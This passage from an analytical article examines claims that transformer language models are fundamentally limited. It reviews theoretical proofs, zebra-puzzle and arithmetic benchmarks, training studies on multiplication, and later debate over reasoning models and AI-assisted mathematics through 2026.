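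The problems do not match well either. According to a footnote in the paper, composition is a specific mathematical concept, while Dziri's "compositionality" is informal and vastly more general. Quanta uses the same term for both. The theorem covers the general problem of evaluating any circuit that the prompt describes, and long multiplication is only one kind of circuit. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can multiply numbers of any given length without writing any steps, if its width grows with the square of the number of digits. The memory argument does not rule out the list task, since the standard procedure has to remember only the last two sums. Zebra puzzles are a better candidate, because general logic puzzles become very hard as they grow, but a puzzle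 with five houses is small.

The 2023 models still failed on large problems when they wrote out their working (chain of thought), even though the proofs show that a transformer can succeed this way. Their failure therefore has more to do with what they had learned than with what the architecture can express.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains the multiplication results more convincingly. Changing almost any digit of either factor can change a digit in the middle of the product. Transformers have trouble learning functions that depend on so many inputs at once, even when some setting of their parameters would compute them. A small model that the team trained on 12-digit multiplication got the digits at both ends right and often missed those in the middle. Dziri's team had seen the same pattern in 2023.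 Each digit of a sum is much less sensitive to the input as a whole, which helps explain why better position labels improved addition much more than multiplication.

Amiri and his co-authors also proved that no choice of position labels removes the problem in an idealized transformer whose heads each look at a single position. The number of steps such a model must write grows at least in proportion to the number of digits. This is consistent with the 2024 result on multiplication, which applies to transformers whose heads can average over many positions. The team also trained small models to write out an efficient procedure, and these models multiplied binary numbers correctly at every length tested, up to 16 digits.

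### What "always beyond" means

Ananthaswamy's claim that some problems "will always be beyond" transformer-based LLMs could mean that for every given model there is some problem too large for it. Peng told the magazine this, and the article's closing section also says that one can always find tasks beyond "a given system's abilities". The same is true of a pocket calculator, and of a person who has to answer without pencil and paper. The claim could also mean that there is some problem that no transformer, however large, will ever solve. The composition proofs do not show this, and Chen and his co-authors show that one more layer is enough for their task.

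Once a model may write intermediate steps, the limit depends on how much it writes. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, build on an earlier proof that whatever a standard model of a computer can do in t steps, a transformer can do in a number of written steps proportional to t. So with enough steps, a transformer can in principle solve any problem that a computer can. Their own theorem is

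CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)).

Here CoT(r(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve in about r(n) written steps on inputs of length n, where r(n) is at least n, and ε is any positive number. The symbol ⊊ means that the second set contains everything in the first and more. For example, transformers can solve some problems in about n^2.1 steps that they cannot solve in about n². Whatever the limit on steps, some problems need more. This supports a version of "always beyond", but ordinary computers have the same kind of limit on their running time, and nobody concludes from it that computers cannot do multistep problems. The theorem also allows numerical precision to grow with the length of the text, whereas a real model has fixed precision and a maximum text length.

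The proofs do not support the magazine's statement that chain of thought "simply extends" the models' ability to do "more sophisticated pattern matching". The transformer that Feng and his co-authors constructed follows a correct procedure on every input up to the chosen length, whether or not anything similar appeared in training. Whether trained models do the same is an empirical question, and the experiments in the article provide evidence only about GPT-3 and GPT-4.

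The article acknowledges that some state-space models, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word, "show similar limitations". *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) derives that result for a single layer by adapting the argument about Faye, Grace and Xavier. The argument applies wherever too little information can pass from one part of a prompt to another, so it is a weak reason to favor other architectures over transformers.

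The article names OpenAI's o1 as one of the largest LLMs but reports no test of it. Ananthaswamy describes models "that have only been trained to predict the next word" as fundamentally limited. That group excludes o1, which OpenAI had trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Every LLM score he gives for multiplication or the puzzles comes from the 2023 study.

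## New tests and a second Quanta article, 2025 to 2026

Three weeks after Quanta published its January article, the website Mind Matters retold it in a more accusing tone. *Programmers admit fundamental limits to chatbot thinking* opens by claiming that developers are "beginning to face up to the fundamental limitations of their products", then reprints the article's closing paragraphs. The sentences about limits in those paragraphs are Ananthaswamy's own, not admissions by programmers. The only person he quotes there is Dziri, who does help to build a language model but had tested other organizations' models. She calls for understanding how the models work, without which "it's really hard to do anything". The post contrasts "the hands-on programmers" with optimists such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman and leaves readers to choose between them. It omits the experiments and their date, so readers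 could not tell that the scores were almost two years old.

Dziri discussed the subject at length on March 12, 2025, in "Limits of Transformers", the first episode of the podcast Women in AI Research. The hosts' description mentions "capabilities and constraints", factuality and ethics, a more balanced framing than "admit". It does not quote her, so readers cannot tell from it whether her views had changed. She continued to lecture on "Faith and Fate" that year, while other researchers tested newer models on the same kinds of problems.

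### Zebra puzzles after reasoning models

Three of Dziri's co-authors from 2023 helped build a larger puzzle test. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 zebra puzzles, 40 for each of 25 sizes, from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six. For each puzzle, a program filled in a grid, listed clues that were true of it, and then deleted clues while ensuring that only one solution remained. A model got credit for a puzzle only if its whole grid was correct.

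The team grouped the puzzles by the number of ways to fill in the grid, which is (N!)^M for N houses and M attributes. Five houses with five attributes allow 120⁵ arrangements, or about 25 billion.

| Model | All puzzles | Under 1,000 arrangements | 1,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 10 billion | Over 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.0% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
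| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

In 2023, GPT-4 solved 10% of the four-by-four puzzles and none of the five-by-five ones. The four-by-four puzzles belong in the column for 1,000 to 1 million arrangements, and the five-by-five ones belong in the last column. The newer tests used different puzzles, but the improvement is far too large for that to explain. o1's lead over DeepSeek-R1 is less certain, because the team ran o1 three times and kept the best result.

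o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are both reasoning models. An early version of o1 wrote about 5,300 hidden tokens per puzzle, compared with about 540 for GPT-4o. Making an ordinary model bigger helped much less, and Llama 3.1 scored only 32.6% with 405 billion parameters. The cleanest comparison comes from Alibaba's Qwen3, which can run with or without long reasoning. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the version with 8 billion parameters scored 84.8% with it and 26.7% without it. This counts against the claim in "Faith and Fate" that written steps cannot fix a weakness caused by producing one word at a time. Reasoning models also work that way, and on puzzles of these sizes the written steps fixed most of the problem once developers had trained the models to use them.

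Lin and colleagues call the decline on larger puzzles a "curse of complexity" and suggest that it reflects "inherent constraints" in LLMs. But they also point out that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves all large cases quickly, so any solver with limited time should show some decline. The size at which the decline begins matters more, and it has increased. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic*, a page that collects scores on this test, lists 97.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 235B Thinking, which leaves 27 puzzles unsolved. Even if all 27 were among the 200 largest, the model solved more than 86% of that group.

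The same study tested the refinement Dziri had recommended in 2023. GPT-4o could often produce a correct solution but could seldom recognize it. When it made 128 attempts at each puzzle, at least one was right for 69.1% of the puzzles, but a majority vote among the attempts solved only 37.6%. Asking it to check its own answer raised its score from 31.7% to 33.0%, and asking again lowered it to 32.1%.

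An outside program can do the checking instead. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026), Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues had an LLM translate each clue into a formal constraint and gave the constraints to a conventional solver. If the solver found no solution or more than one, the LLM revised its translation. This method raised the score of a small version of Qwen3 from 52.7% to 84.9% overall, and from zero to 51.5% on the largest puzzles.

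Skaisgiris and colleagues write that LLMs working alone "continue to struggle with elementary logical reasoning problems". Their scores are weak evidence that this is true of current models, because they tested fairly small models and limited each answer to 4,096 tokens. Under that limit, a version of Qwen3-4B trained for long reasoning scored 27.5%, while Alibaba reports 81.0% for Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode. The model probably reached the limit before finishing many puzzles, and the score alone does not distinguish those failures from bad reasoning.

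Irrelevant clues may still make logic puzzles harder for chatbots. In *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini solved 42% of four-by-five puzzles that contained five irrelevant clues. OpenAI's o1 had solved 78% of the ZebraLogic puzzles in the size group that includes four-by-five, but the models and puzzles differ, so the irrelevant clues may not account for the whole gap.

### What standard training misses in multiplication

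Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) mention in a footnote to *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* that some recent proprietary models solve multi-digit multiplication problems but may rely on tools. A model that uses a calculator can get the right product without having learned the method. The paper, which is the full account of the University of Chicago study, examines what a small transformer learns without tools.

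Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0. The quantity the model needs at position k of the product is

ĉ(k) = sum of all products a(i) × b(j) with i + j = k, plus the carry from position k − 1.

The last digit of ĉ(k) goes into the answer and the rest is carried. For 12 × 34, position 0 gives 2 × 4 = 8. Position 1 gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so one writes 0 and carries 1. Position 2 gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the product is 408. With four-digit factors, a middle position combines up to four products with a carry that depends on all the positions to its right.

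Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 four-digit multiplication problems and their answers. It got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole products. It learned the digits near both ends of the product but never the middle four. A 12-layer model did no better.

Two other training methods worked. In implicit chain of thought, the training examples at first included the written steps. At each stage, the researchers deleted eight tokens from the start of the steps, until only the problem and the answer remained. The resulting model answered all 1,000 test problems correctly without writing any steps. The other method, which raised accuracy to 99%, kept the standard examples but also trained the model to predict ĉ(k) as it produced each digit.

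The result suggests that GPT2-XL's failure within its training range, which Dziri's team had reported, could have come from the training signal. It does not apply to GPT-3's collapse on longer numbers, because Bai and colleagues trained and tested only on multiplying two four-digit numbers.

The University of Chicago went further in its announcement, stating that "even state-of-the-art systems fail" at the task. But the new experiments involved only small models, and Bai and colleagues write in a footnote that some recent systems do not fail. Their remark that scaling does not help is also too strong, since in the same sentence they cite a 2023 study in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters reached 95%.

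In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) disputes that multiplication inherently requires a model to connect distant digits. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid. Repeatedly applying one rule to each cell and its neighbors moved the products into the right places and passed on the carries. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of up to six binary digits, then multiplied correctly at every length Wei tried, up to 4,096 digits.

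This task is easier than the one a chatbot faces, because the grid already contains the single-digit products and Wei gave the network the correct result of every step during training. Small transformers trained in the same way also learned each single step perfectly, but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei attributes this to attention weights that suit a small grid but turn into noise on a large one. The result is still some evidence of a weakness in the architecture itself, though the transformers tested had only a few thousand parameters.

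### Carrying errors in long additions

The compounding-error argument in "Faith and Fate" assumed that a model has a fixed chance of failing at each step. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of that assumption. The researchers, all at Google, asked models released in 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers and write just the answer, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model became less accurate as the numbers got longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

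Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. In a close carry error, it carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10. For example, it might answer 69 for 24 + 35, or 50 for 24 + 36.

Bie and colleagues tested whether models make errors on close carries independently and at a fixed rate. They took problems with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many each model got right before its first carry error. The counts were often near those expected from a fixed rate, especially for Google's small Gemma 3 model. Several models were more accurate on the last close carry than a fixed rate would imply.

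The result supports the assumption only for one kind of error under one kind of prompt. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro erred mostly by misaligning the numbers, which is a different kind of error. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, apparently because its tokenizer groups digits in threes. The study does not test the argument's other assumption, that a model recovers from a mistake only by luck, because the analysis stops at the first error and the prompt gave the models no reason to show or revise any working.

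### OMEGA and the limits of reinforcement learning

Dziri returned to these questions in a study that she advised jointly with Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and presented in July 2025 at an Apple workshop on reasoning and planning. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, wrote 40 templates that generate mathematics problems at controlled levels of difficulty. They used them to test three kinds of generalization:

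- Exploratory generalization applies a familiar method to a harder case, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after practicing on an octagon.
- Compositional generalization combines skills learned separately, such as finding common factors of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials.
- Transformative generalization replaces a familiar method that has become impractical, for instance by counting too many cases and subtracting the excess instead of listing every case.

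In 2023, "Faith and Fate" treated the failure to multiply longer numbers as a failure of composition, but under the terms used here, multiplying longer numbers would count as exploratory.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems in each experiment, using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Exploratory generalization improved most. On zebra puzzles, training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy by 61 percentage points at those levels and by 53 points on harder puzzles. GPT-3 had shown no comparable gains after its fine-tuning in 2023. In geometry, however, accuracy on harder problems rose by only 8 points. For greatest common factors, accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3% even after training on levels 1 to 4.

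Training greatly improved the model on some individual skills, including by nearly 70 points on one geometry task, but usually helped little on problems that combined two skills. The best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a new method. On one matrix task, training lowered the model's score by 30 points, from 70%, perhaps because it reinforced the familiar method. These results come from a small model after a short training run, so they cannot show what reinforcement learning does at the scale of the leading laboratories.

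Sun and colleagues also tested four leading reasoning models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, and accuracy fell toward zero at the highest levels. Compounding errors were only part of the reason. On the easiest problems, about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses contained the right answer before the model changed it. On harder matrix problems, the share of its written reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% to below 40%, while its calculations became more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 was guessing more, which the fixed-error model of 2023 does not describe.

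Like "Faith and Fate", the paper refers to "the fundamental limits of transformers" without testing another architecture. It also warns that training on targeted examples may be a "short-term fix" that hides deeper weaknesses. Ananthaswamy had used almost the same words in January without attributing them to a scientist. The paper shows that some researchers, including Dziri, shared at least part of his judgment.

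### Quanta's second look at reasoning

Sun and colleagues wrote that their results agreed with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper in which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four kinds of artificial puzzle. The Apple team reported a "complete accuracy collapse" beyond a certain difficulty. The paper became a central piece of evidence in the dispute that Quanta Magazine covered on July 31, 2026, in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a first-person essay that does not mention Dziri. Its author asks how models can win mathematical medals yet fail simple tests.

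Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University offers "approximate retrieval" as a working hypothesis, placing it between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a reasoning model has absorbed a huge number of worked examples, and the text it writes before answering makes suitable pieces more likely to come up next, rather than recording any thinking. He compares this to mumbling words to jog one's memory. The idea resembles the subgraph matching that Dziri's team had proposed, extended to models that write long chains of thought.

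Several experiments suggest that models' answers do not always depend on what their written reasoning says. Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. A group at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had little effect on their answers. These results are consistent with the 2023 finding by Dziri's team that models could give correct answers with faulty working.

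They are weaker evidence that the model does no reasoning. The Chicago multiplication model wrote no steps, but the researchers found that it stored partial products internally and used them in the right order. A model can carry out a procedure that its text does not show. Qwen3's puzzle scores with and without the text show that the text still has some use. Most likely, some written steps matter a great deal and many do not.

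Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that reasoning models work better than ordinary LLMs, but she is concerned about whether they can be trusted. "You want the right answer for the right reason", she says. Her own research found that models could do well on visual puzzles by using superficial shortcuts. In mathematics or programming, someone can check the result, and she compares such uses to AlphaFold, whose protein structure predictions are valuable even though nobody knows quite how it makes them. Without an independent check, people have to rely on the process, and a shortcut that worked on the test may fail on the next case.

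Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the Apple results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models. He said models since GPT-5.5 do not have the problem. That is plausible, given how quickly the puzzle scores rose, but he cited no new run of Apple's tests and said it would be interesting to revisit them. Even if he is right about newer models, the older ones did fail. Apple did not make its researchers available to respond.

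In January 2025, Quanta stated, without attributing the claim to anyone, that LLMs are "fundamentally" matching patterns. Eighteen months later, the magazine attributed a similar view to one researcher, called it a hypothesis, and included objections to it.

### The mathematics of 2026

Kambhampati and Bubeck agree about one achievement, an OpenAI reasoning model's disproof in May 2026 of the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Bubeck told Quanta that the model had reasoned "like a human would", without the proof-checking program Lean. He also said that OpenAI had released the model's chain of thought, but the company published a summary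 that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Outsiders therefore cannot check his description of how the model found the proof.

The result was one of many successes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

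These results count most heavily against Ananthaswamy's statement that successes in extending transformers "increasingly look like short-term fixes", because OpenAI's model used chain of thought, one of the two methods he had in mind. For the strongest models, they also count against Dziri's more careful suggestion that LLMs might not be able to reason beyond what they had seen, since the disproof was new and could not have been in the training text. Kambhampati can reply that the model combined familiar steps, but mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known techniques. To remain testable, his account would have to specify a result that retrieval could not produce.

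The proofs Quanta reported in 2025 are unaffected because they allow for models that write long chains of thought. A model's correct proof also does not answer Mitchell's question, since the proof is correct however the model arrived at it. A count of solved problems omits failed attempts, so it cannot show how often a model would get a long but routine calculation right.
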